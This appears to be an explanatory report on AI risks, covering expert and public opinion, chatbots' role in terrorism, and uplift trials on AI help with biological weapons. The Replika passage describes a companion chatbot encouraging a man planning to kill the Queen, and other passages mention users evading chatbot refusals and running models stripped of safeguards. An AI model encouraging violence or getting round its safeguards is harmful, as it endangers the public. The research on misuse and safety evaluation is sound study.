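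Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Those tournaments used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, 800 million deaths in one case, so the figures are not directly comparable. But studies of long-range forecasting have found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than people with a good forecasting record do.

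### Experts and the public on jobs

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared two Pew surveys from 2024. The first, in August, covered 5,410 American adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel. The second, from August to October, covered 1,013 people who had written papers for or spoken at any of 21 AI conferences. Nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of the AI profession, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers, and their results describe only those who replied.

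Among the experts, 39% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. The public's figure had risen to 71% by June 2026. The experts answered more than two years ago, before METR's time horizon for the best models had reached an hour, and many may have changed their minds since.

Experts and the public agreed more closely about particular occupations. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer cashiers, and about half or more of each expected fewer journalists, factory workers and software engineers. Experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer jobs compared with 33% of the public. Experts can expect all of these losses and still not expect fewer jobs overall if they think new kinds of work will appear. The public may be less confident that new work will appear.

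The public and the experts differed even more in their concerns than in their predictions. The study's second chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, reports that 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were extremely or very concerned about job losses. About two-thirds of the experts were that concerned about people using AI to impersonate others. The public worried about it more than the experts did, but the gap was much smaller than for jobs. Pew asked neither group about terrorists or hackers.

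### Experts and the public on crime

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares how 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public judged 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and how good or bad they were overall. The approach belongs to the same tradition as Slovic's studies of dread.

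The experts generally thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. But the two groups' ratings were similar for criminal use of AI and for AI that diagnoses illness. They disagreed most about scenarios such as AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions.

The result for crime suggests that the public's fear of criminals using AI is not due only to ignorance. This evidence is weak, though, because on average only about 25 experts rated each scenario (119 × 15 / 71). Experts and the public could also give similar ratings for different reasons. An expert might be thinking of automated hacking, and a member of the public of a cloned voice on the phone.

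The experts also gave benefits more weight relative to risks when judging whether a development was good or bad. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AI crime is but disagree about AI as a whole.

Most AI researchers may not share the Delphi panel's alarm about catastrophe. In a survey reported by Responsible AI UK, 11% of researchers named malicious use as their biggest worry, 10% named misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3% named AI escaping human control and threatening human existence. The order is similar to the Delphi panel's, with misuse ahead of jobs, but no single worry dominated the survey.

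### The International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues published in early 2026, describes what the evidence supports and how strong it is, but doesn't rank the dangers or give probabilities.

| Danger | Well supported | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and other crime | Criminals use AI for these purposes | How common and how damaging this is |
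| Cyberattacks | AI can find flaws in software and write malicious code, and criminals and state-backed hackers use it | Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI can give detailed, expert-level laboratory instructions | How much practical obstacles still stop people who want to make such weapons |
| Work | AI is likely to automate many kinds of office work | Whether new jobs will make up for the losses |

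The conclusions are firmest about how people already use AI and what it can do, and much weaker about whether harm has risen. On weapons, Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. The companies' uncertainty does not prove that a novice could succeed. Bengio and colleagues also found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

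Because so many experts contributed, the report is more cautious than most individual forecasts. It is also becoming dated, since by November 2026 AI agents could complete much longer tasks than when it came out. An estimate of how much AI could help hackers in 2025 may be too low for the models of late 2026.

### Whose expertise counts?

Most of these experts know about AI, but the questions are only partly about AI. A computer scientist is well placed to judge whether a model can write malware, but not whether more people will become victims. The same applies to Pew's question about truck drivers. About half of the experts, but only 19% of the public, thought today's AI would drive better than people do. The experts may well be right, but the number of truck drivers in 20 years also depends on laws, insurance and the price of the trucks.

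According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi panel included risk managers from banks and other companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and government policymakers. But panelists had to have worked on AI risk or published about it, so a police detective with 20 years of fraud experience, or an economist who studied unemployment but not AI, would not have qualified.

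People who choose a career in AI risk are probably more worried about it than the average researcher. People could also nominate themselves for the panel, and only 20% of those the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their panel more worried than experts in general. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, so its answers are weak evidence of how specialists elsewhere see the same risks.

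The experts Pew surveyed may instead lean toward optimism because their salaries depend on AI. Of these experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Their views also seem to vary with their employer. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

Pay can't fully explain the optimism, because men and women in the same profession also disagreed. Among the men, 63% expected AI to be good for the United States, compared with 36% of the women, although both groups were about equally worried about job losses. Company employees don't always play down the danger either, since Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs is gloomier than what most of Pew's experts expected. Only 4% of the Delphi panel worked for companies that build the most advanced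 models, so company loyalty can have had little effect on its ratings.

Police and intelligence agencies see plots that AI researchers never hear about, and labour economists know how earlier machines changed employment. But both groups may judge AI by outdated models, a mistake AI researchers are better placed to avoid.

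## Have chatbots led to more terrorism?

There is no good evidence that chatbots have increased terrorism, though terrorists have used them, mostly to produce and translate propaganda. In a few attacks and plots, police or prosecutors have said that the attacker asked a chatbot for advice. Terrorists killed 5,582 people worldwide in 2025, the lowest total since at least 2007, although deaths in Western countries rose sharply. Most deaths from terrorism occur in countries at war, so a small effect of AI would not show up in the world total.

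The number of terrorism cases involving chatbots depends on how terrorism is defined. Under European Union law, a serious crime is terrorism if the offender aims to intimidate a population, force a government to act or destabilise a country. Someone who attacks a public target out of despair or a private grievance may not meet that definition, and this may be true of the attackers in two of the best-known cases involving chatbots.

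### Propaganda and translation

Extremists' best-documented use of AI is for propaganda. Baele's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* collects examples from the early 2020s. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorist content online, found fake neo-Nazi images on far-right channels of the messaging app Telegram and fake posters from al-Qaeda. It also found supporters of Islamic State using AI to transcribe and translate Arabic statements. Other researchers reported synthetic jihadist hymns, deepfake news videos from al-Qaeda's supporters and AI-generated racist memes on the message board 4chan. Baele still judged extremists' use of AI to be "sporadic and disjointed".

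Craanen, Allen and Atamuradova (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence for Counter Extremism*. They work with Hedayah, a centre in the United Arab Emirates that aims to prevent extremism. They reviewed 52 publications and held five roundtables with experts from universities, technology companies, governments and civil society. The experts agreed that terrorists were still experimenting with AI and that translation was a common use. Most of the publications predicted what terrorists might do with AI instead of examining what they were doing. Some of the dangers discussed involved things that AI could not yet do.

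At least among jihadists, the use of AI for propaganda has gradually increased since then, possibly because their supporters are getting younger, according to the *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) by Europol, the EU's police agency. Left-wing and anarchist extremists disagree about whether to use AI, though some probably do. Much of the AI-made material that Europol saw was hateful but legal, because companies train most AI tools to refuse illegal requests. Some users look for ways around the refusals and share what they find.

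Nobody has reliably counted AI-made terrorist propaganda. European police forces and Europol assessed 81,862 pieces of suspected terrorist content in 2025 and reported 61,412 to the companies hosting them, but Europol does not say how many were made with AI.

AI probably helps propagandists somewhat. Baele argues that time, money and skilled staff used to limit how much extremists could publish, and that AI reduces the need for all of them. In 2014 and 2015, Islamic State relied on translators and members who spoke foreign languages. A single supporter can now publish in many languages. But free translation websites existed long before ChatGPT, so chatbots help less than a comparison with human translators suggests.

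Human staff still seem to matter in making propaganda. In 2025 Turkish and Pakistani authorities arrested a core member of Al-Azaim, the most prominent media outlet supporting Islamic State, and its output fell sharply. If AI could do most of the work, losing one person should have mattered less. Over the same period, individual supporters, many of them young, made more videos of their own. They often took clips from official propaganda, news or video games and added hymns or speeches.

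More propaganda does not necessarily cause more attacks. Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, pointed out that the large amount of harmful content people produce online leads to little terrorism. He also noted that extremely persuasive propaganda already existed, such as the far right's veneration of past attackers as "saints". Jonathan Hall, a barrister, was Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from 2019 to November 2026, a role that gave him access to secret information and required him to report to Parliament.

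### Recruitment and radicalising conversation

Because a chatbot can reply, unlike a poster or a video, people fear that it will agree with a lonely person's grievances day after day until he acts on them.

The clearest case predates ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had held long, intimate conversations with a Replika companion chatbot that he treated as a girlfriend. Baele writes that these conversations contributed to his resolve. The chatbot's makers had designed it to go along with the user's preferences and encourage his projects, though not to promote violence.

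Chail got encouragement from the chatbot rather than information, so a search engine could not have replaced it. It's much harder to know whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot. A court sentenced him for treason, not terrorism, and Hall calls the case "terrorism-adjacent".

In his 2025 report Hall wrote that he knew of no chatbots designed to radicalise terrorists. Extremists have made hateful ones, however. According to Baele, 4chan users turned LLaMA, a language model released by Meta, into an antisemitic chatbot. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained another model on three years of posts from a 4chan board and had it post tens of thousands of messages there automatically. Users took a long time to work out why the board had become so busy. The stunt showed that a language model could pass for a crowd of like-minded people, but not that its messages changed anyone's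 views, and the board was already extreme.

Europol reports that extremists used chatbots in 2025 to boost recruitment and promote their ideologies, but none of its case examples involves a chatbot. Europol distinguishes chatbots from simpler bots, which choose from a limited set of prepared answers. *Teenager convicted of terror offences after being encouraged by Russian extremists* (Stevens, 2026) describes a British case where that distinction matters. A bot on Telegram sent a 15-year-old daily messages urging him to attack a synagogue. Prosecutors said that Russian speakers were behind the messages and that AI may have written them. A recruiter can send daily messages without a language model, so AI may have made the recruiter's work easier or contributed nothing.

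French police arrested a 17-year-old from the Sarthe region for planning attacks. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025), he and his lawyer said that ChatGPT had influenced his radicalisation. That may be true, but a defendant has a reason to blame the software.

Young people seem to become radicalised faster than they used to. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), a yearly count of attacks and deaths, radicalisation took an average of 18 months in 2005 and 13 months in 2016, and can now take only weeks. Young people accounted for 42% of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America in 2025, three times the share in 2021. The institute blames short propaganda videos, the algorithms that recommend them, and recruiters who exploit young people's vulnerability.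 Part of the acceleration came before 2016, when modern chatbots did not exist. The same teenagers now use chatbots and watch the videos, so the effects are hard to separate.

### Attackers who asked for advice

In several cases from 2025, a suspect had asked a chatbot for advice. On 1 January a serving American special forces soldier parked a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump Hotel in Las Vegas, set off an explosive device inside it and shot himself before the device exploded. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT questions while preparing, and the local sheriff called this a "game-changer". OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. OpenAI has an interest in that account, but a trained soldier with a search engine could plausibly have managed without ChatGPT. The FBI later described the case as a suicide.

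On the same day, an attacker killed 14 people on Bourbon Street in New Orleans. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) quotes a report by Steven Stalinsky, who lists this attack alongside Las Vegas because the man used Meta's "AI-enabled" smart glasses to prepare for it and carry it out. The glasses contain a camera as well as an AI assistant, so wearing them is not evidence that he asked a chatbot for anything. An ordinary small camera could also have filmed the street.

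In March 2025 a 16-year-old from the Israeli town of Tira entered a police station with a blade. The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to the indictment, he had discussed options and methods with ChatGPT before choosing a plan. The conversation may have helped him decide, but the method he chose needs no instructions.

A chatbot may have mattered more in Palm Springs, California, where a man bombed a fertility clinic in May 2025, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal prosecutors said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Information about explosives is available elsewhere online, though a chatbot can save time by answering follow-up questions. Prosecutors also charged another man with supplying the bomber with chemicals, which suggests that he needed help getting materials as well as information.

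VOL.AT, an Austrian news site, reports that a court in Vienna convicted a young man of belonging to a terrorist association, among other offences, and sentenced him to two years in prison, of which he must serve eight months. He had talked to ChatGPT about making and storing explosives as part of his fantasies about an attack. The court acquitted him of training for terrorist purposes, and the presiding judge said there was no evidence that he was preparing a specific crime.

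These cases support the claim that people use chatbots when they plan violence. They are much weaker evidence that chatbots make attackers more capable, because nobody can rerun an attack without the chatbot. A chatbot can explain an answer again or fit it to the user's situation, which a list of search results can't, but it may also refuse, invent facts or leave a record of the conversation. More such cases will turn up simply because more people are using chatbots.

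### Present and future danger in official assessments

Europol does not mention AI in its five key findings on terrorism in 2025, but later in the report it describes current uses of AI, including preliminary research for attacks. It also reports that AI gave right-wing extremists new opportunities to gather information for planning. It does not say how many attacks or arrests involved AI.

Technology may have made sophisticated attacks easier, but few attackers in the EU seem to have taken advantage of this yet. Europol writes that modern technology "continued to lower the barriers" to such attacks, even for people acting alone. But of the 22 attacks that terrorists completed in the EU in 2025, lone actors carried out 12, and nine of those 12 used a blade. The other three used a gun, a vehicle and a homemade incendiary device. Eight of the nine completed jihadist attacks were stabbings,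 and in the ninth the attacker drove a car into a crowd.

Europol is more cautious about the future, expecting simple attacks to continue and perhaps become more frequent. It also thinks new technology and the rapid spread of technical knowledge may make complex attacks easier, and it sees young, technically skilled people as a particular risk.

Hall's 2025 report is also mostly about the future. He wrote that terrorists "will" exploit AI, and examined seven kinds of harm that might follow. He called radicalisation by chatbots the most difficult problem for the law, because a chatbot cannot commit a crime and nobody knows in advance what it will write. He set out the argument that the absence of attacks enabled by AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown", but noted that the internet had changed terrorism while lawmakers were slow to react. He said the government should consider a narrow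 new offence of making or supplying programs designed to stir up hatred.

*The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) lists the main features of terrorism in Britain that year. They include online inspiration, lone attackers, conspiracy theories, personal grievances and the involvement of children, but not AI, though Hall, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, planned to devote his last annual report to the digital side of terrorism.

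Experts who contributed to Hedayah's April 2025 research, including some from the United Nations' Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, overwhelmingly agreed that terrorists' use of AI was experimental. AI agents have become much more capable since then. Europol's latest report covers 2025 and Hall's covers 2024, so none of these assessments describes what terrorists could do with the models of late 2026.

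### Attacks and deaths before and after 2022

If chatbots had caused a large wave of terrorism, it should have appeared in the yearly totals of attacks. The Institute for Economics & Peace counts attacks worldwide, and Europol counts completed, failed and foiled attacks in the EU.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths worldwide | 8,654 | 7,714 | 5,582 |
| Attacks in Western countries | 32 | 52 | 53 |
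| Attacks in the EU, including foiled ones | 94 | 58 | 45 |
| Jihadist attacks in the EU, including foiled ones | 14 | 24 | 24 |
| Terrorism arrests in the EU | 426 | 449 | 486 |

The table includes a correction to the EU total for 2023. Europol's table shows 120 attacks that year because France reported three years of separatist violence at once. Of the 70 separatist attacks in that total, four took place in 2021 and 22 in 2022. Without separatist attacks, the EU had 50 attacks in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 45 in 2025. These totals are nearly level, but all three years came after ChatGPT's release, so they can't provide a before-and-after comparison.

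Terrorists killed 10,882 people worldwide in 2015, the most in any year since 2007. Hall (2025) reports that deaths rose by more than 20% in 2023, which implies roughly 7,000 deaths in 2022. Most of the 2023 increase came from Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October, which killed 1,150 people by the institute's count. Deaths then fell for two years, to well below the 2022 level.

The fall does not show that chatbots are harmless. In 2025 about 1% of terrorism deaths, or roughly 60, occurred outside countries in conflict. If chatbots had doubled those deaths, the world total would have risen by about 1%. Deaths in Burkina Faso alone fell by 686. Changes of that size have nothing to do with ChatGPT and would hide any effect it had in Europe or America.

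The West is a better place to look, because chatbots are common there and few countries are at war. Terrorists killed 57 people there in 2025, almost four times as many as the year before. But the number of attacks barely changed, and the yearly total can depend heavily on one or two attacks. About half of the deaths in 2025 came from the attacks in New Orleans and at Bondi Beach in Sydney, where two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration.

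The rise from 32 Western attacks in 2023 to 52 in 2024 is better evidence of an AI effect. It is slightly larger than chance would usually produce if attacks were independent, which they are not. But the war in Gaza began in October 2023 and antisemitic violence increased, so nobody can tell from the totals alone how much of the rise, if any, came from chatbots. The 2024 total was also still far below the 176 attacks of 2017.

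The figures can't rule out a moderate effect either. A total of 53 attacks would have to change by about 21, or 40%, to be distinguishable from chance, so five or ten additional attacks in the West in 2025 would not be detectable.

Figures for 2026 will be even harder to interpret. The Institute for Economics & Peace expects terrorism to increase because of the US-Israeli war on Iran, open conflict between Pakistan and Afghanistan, and the escape of more than 20,000 people from camps in Syria that held Islamic State fighters and their families. If deaths rise, these wars and escapes would be a more likely cause than AI, although people who blame AI will be able to cite the increase.

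### Would secret use leave a trace?

A sceptic of the official assessments could object that the known cases are only those in which police found a chat history, and that careful terrorists would leave none.

People who try to hide often leave evidence anyway. Muhammad Billal, whom an English court sentenced in July 2026 for preparing a terrorist attack, had searched online for how police find people. He bought a new SIM card, subscribed to a service that hides internet traffic, and used an encrypted messaging app that requires no phone number. *R v Muhammad Billal Sentencing Remarks* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) nevertheless lists his searches, including those about avoiding detection. In Belgium, two young men who had tried to make explosives came to the authorities' attention in September 2025 because of their internet searches.

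British police also have a legal reason to look for chats about weapons or targets, because collecting information of practical use to a terrorist is an offence. Hall concluded that this covers answers from a chatbot. A private chat that only encourages a person's hatred is in most cases not a terrorism offence, because nobody has published anything to another person. Prosecutors have less reason to bring such a chat to court, and it may never become public. Radicalisation by chatbot could therefore be more common than the published cases suggest.

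The people who get caught are also a biased sample. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that authorities foiled 97% of plots involving minors between 2022 and 2025, compared with 68% of plots involving only adults. Many of the suspects in the chatbot cases were teenagers. A competent adult might run a downloaded model on a home computer, where no company would see the questions, and destroy the computer afterwards.

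Terrorists could be using chatbots secretly, but if thousands of them were getting effective help, the extra attacks would be visible even if their cause was not. Western countries have not seen a surge on that scale. The possibility of secret use is a much stronger objection to the claim that chatbots have had no effect at all, because a few additional attacks, or a few more deaths in attacks that would have happened anyway, could go unnoticed.

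### Will, materials and secrecy

A common explanation for why terrorism has not surged is that a lack of information was never the main obstacle. Few people want to kill strangers, and those who do need materials and enough secrecy to avoid arrest. Terrorist manuals were already online before chatbots, and knife attacks don't require them.

The evidence fits this fairly well. Europol found that jihadists in the EU went on discussing complex attacks in 2025 but lacked the operational experience or contacts to carry them out. The British boy recruited by the Telegram bot did not lack information, as he already had bomb-making manuals, chemicals, a crossbow and five knives at home when the police searched it. Secrecy matters too, because any accomplice might talk. In the West, lone attackers were three times more likely to succeed than groups of two or more.

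The same evidence suggests how chatbots could eventually increase terrorism. If would-be attackers fail because they have no experienced contacts, a chatbot that can answer detailed questions might partly replace those contacts. It would also let a lone attacker get advice without confiding in anyone who might go to the police. This is harder with the most popular chatbots, because they may refuse to help and the companies that run them may report users, but neither obstacle applies to a model that someone has downloaded and altered.

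Chail's case suggests that a chatbot's replies can also strengthen a person's intention to kill. The argument that attackers lack will more than knowledge therefore applies to chatbots' planning advice but not to their persuasion. It is also weaker for attacks that require scarce expertise, because almost anyone can use a knife or a car, but very few people know how to make a biological or chemical weapon.

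## Could chatbots help terrorists make biological or chemical weapons?

Nobody has confirmed a case of a terrorist making a biological or chemical weapon with a chatbot's help. On written tasks, people who use AI produce better answers and plans than people who only have the internet. In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI did not significantly help beginners, but the trial used models from mid-2025. By late 2026, Anthropic was treating its strongest models as able to give people with basic technical training serious help with known weapons, and was relying on safeguards to prevent this.

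### Rare attacks and expected harm

Terrorists have seldom used biological weapons, and most of their attempts killed nobody. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for RAND, cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36, or about 0.02%, involved a biological weapon. (The study misprints this share as 0.0001%.) Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, or about nine in total.

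Specialists worry anyway because an epidemic can kill people on other continents, while a bomb or a poison harms people near it. The knowledge is also hard to restrict. In Chivers (2026), *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, a Google DeepMind researcher points out that information AI uses to make a vaccine could also be used to make a weapon. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that because scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses, governments should build several layers of defence before anyone shows that AI-made weapons work. But those scientists were trained, so their success is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

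The usual way to weigh a rare disaster is expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by its size. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 0.1% chance of an attack that kills a million people, and that AI raises the chance to 0.2%:

- Without AI: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year
- With AI: 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year

Raising the annual risk of an attack that kills a million people from 0.1% to 0.2% would add an average of 1,000 deaths a year, almost a fifth of the number that terrorists killed worldwide in 2025. Yet the change would almost certainly not show up in the record of attacks, because the chance of 50 years without such an attack would fall only from 95% to 90%.

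The result of this calculation depends entirely on the probability, which nobody can measure. If the chance rose from one in a million to two in a million, the result would be one extra death a year.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to make estimates of the risk less speculative by breaking an attack into stages. Its risk model has six parameters, including how many people have the means and the intent, how often they succeed technically and in carrying out the attack, and how likely an epidemic is to follow. The model multiplies the stages together, so doubling the success rate at one stage doubles the total risk if the others stay the same.

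The GovAI report considers a case in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a dangerous virus and also helps them plan an attack. In that case, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding an expected 12,000 deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the rise in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so most of the expected harm comes from an event unlike any recorded terrorist attack.

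### Trials of written plans

An uplift trial can test whether AI helps people with one step toward making a biological or chemical weapon. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI, and experts grade the results, ideally without knowing who used AI.

In RAND's trial, Mouton and colleagues gave 12 teams of three researchers up to seven weeks to plan an imaginary biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023. Eight specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biology and for practicality, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the two:

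viability = √(biological score × operational score)

Teams that planned attacks with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and teams without one scored 3.52. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. Each plan was scored on two measures and had to succeed on both, so a plan with scores of 9 and 1 got 3 overall rather than the simple average of 5. No plan was good enough to carry out. The teams' own skills seemed to matter more than AI. One of the chatbots refused many questions, which sent its users back to search engines.

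OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of the biologists and half of the students had GPT-4, and the biologists' version didn't refuse dangerous questions. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, biologists averaged 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 and students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 25 people in each group, the trial could have detected only very large effects.

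Walsh (2024) warned against treating these two results as conclusive, since both had serious limitations. The results are also out of date, because the models tested were much weaker than today's.

Later trials found larger gains. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with the internet alone. Anthropic's results for an earlier model, published in March 2025, showed a mild gain, and even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

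Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Ten people without a scientific background worked on the written questions for two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the computer tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. The AI users also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the AI models alone scored higher than the beginners using them, so some people must have failed to get the right answer from the model or rejected it.

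AI also helped experts in trials with 33 PhD-level biologists. Anthropic ran the trials for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes its safety tests of the model. Biologists with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. Graders still judged none of the biologists' plans fully workable.

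### A trial in the laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was unclear whether this ability would help a beginner in a laboratory, according to a METR post by a co-author of a later trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran that trial to test the question for Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

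Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and paid them to attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless virus. They had safety training but no instructions on how to do the work. One group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked all AI tools, including AI summaries in search results.

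| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the AI group did slightly worse, by one person. Only the difference in the last row of the table is statistically significant by the usual standard. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

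Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a moderate hindrance, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Beginners seem to have had trouble with both the hands-on work and the chatbots. Participants with and without AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling. The models often gave wrong answers on the more technical tasks, and beginners would have found the errors hard to spot. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

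The result can't rule out a substantial effect. So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

### What the trials miss

The written trials tested knowledge, not skill with laboratory equipment. The laboratory trial tested that skill, but a real attacker would face more obstacles than the volunteers did. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, and the volunteers never had to hide what they were doing.

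In other ways, the trial may understate the risk. The volunteers had eight weeks and a bonus for finishing, whereas a determined group could work for years, recruit someone with training and repeat a failed step as often as it liked. Experienced people may be the more serious concern, because they can recognise a wrong answer and already know how to work in a laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial of AI with trained biologists.

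The models in the trials are also old by now. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025, and by late 2026 people were using several newer generations of models and had more practice with them. The researchers say their result should not be used as an estimate of the worst case.

Not everyone at RAND shares the cautious conclusion of its 2024 study. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) uses examples to argue that models "are already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". Although examples can show that a model gives good guidance, finding out whether people succeed with it requires a trial.

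All these trials concern biology, and there is much less public evidence on chemical weapons. *The Day AI Creates a Biological Weapon* (MIT Technology Review, 2026, in Japanese) mentions that an AI drug-discovery tool can generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. That tool is not a chatbot, and somebody would still have to make the substance and use it without being caught. The article also says that quite a few scientists think present safeguards are sufficient. Chemical weapons can't spread from person to person, so the largest plausible harm is smaller than for an epidemic.

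### What developers say about their newest models

Anthropic sorts the danger into two levels. CB-1 covers serious help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers new kinds of weapon, and here the company looks at whether a model could stand in for rare experts. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

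In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. These judgments are hard to compare over time because the company had changed its threshold for new weapons in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

Developers often apply a label like the first level as a precaution, so it does not mean that Anthropic has watched a beginner make a weapon. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it treated the model as "High capability" in biology and chemistry despite lacking definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause serious harm. A high rating may also work as advertising, but it obliges the company to add safeguards that annoy customers.

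### Forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the experts' median estimates and the expected deaths, assuming such an epidemic would kill exactly 100,000 people.

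| Scenario | Chance in 2028 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

The chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is about 3% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 14% if it is 1.5%. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so terrorism accounts for only part of the risk.

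Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply a 1.5% risk, five times their starting estimate. But answers to "what if" questions are a poor guide to what people will believe when the event happens, and a model can pass a test without making its users more capable.

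The Active Site trial let the institute check this. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%.

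Sixty-five people answered again after learning the real figures. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a man-made outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change makes sense if they think the danger comes mainly from skilled people or accidents, since the failed prediction was about beginners.

Parry and colleagues also asked about future trials. If 25% of an AI group and only 5% of an internet group succeeded, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. Participants did not expect such a result soon. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, because the earlier panel badly underestimated AI's progress on the virology test.

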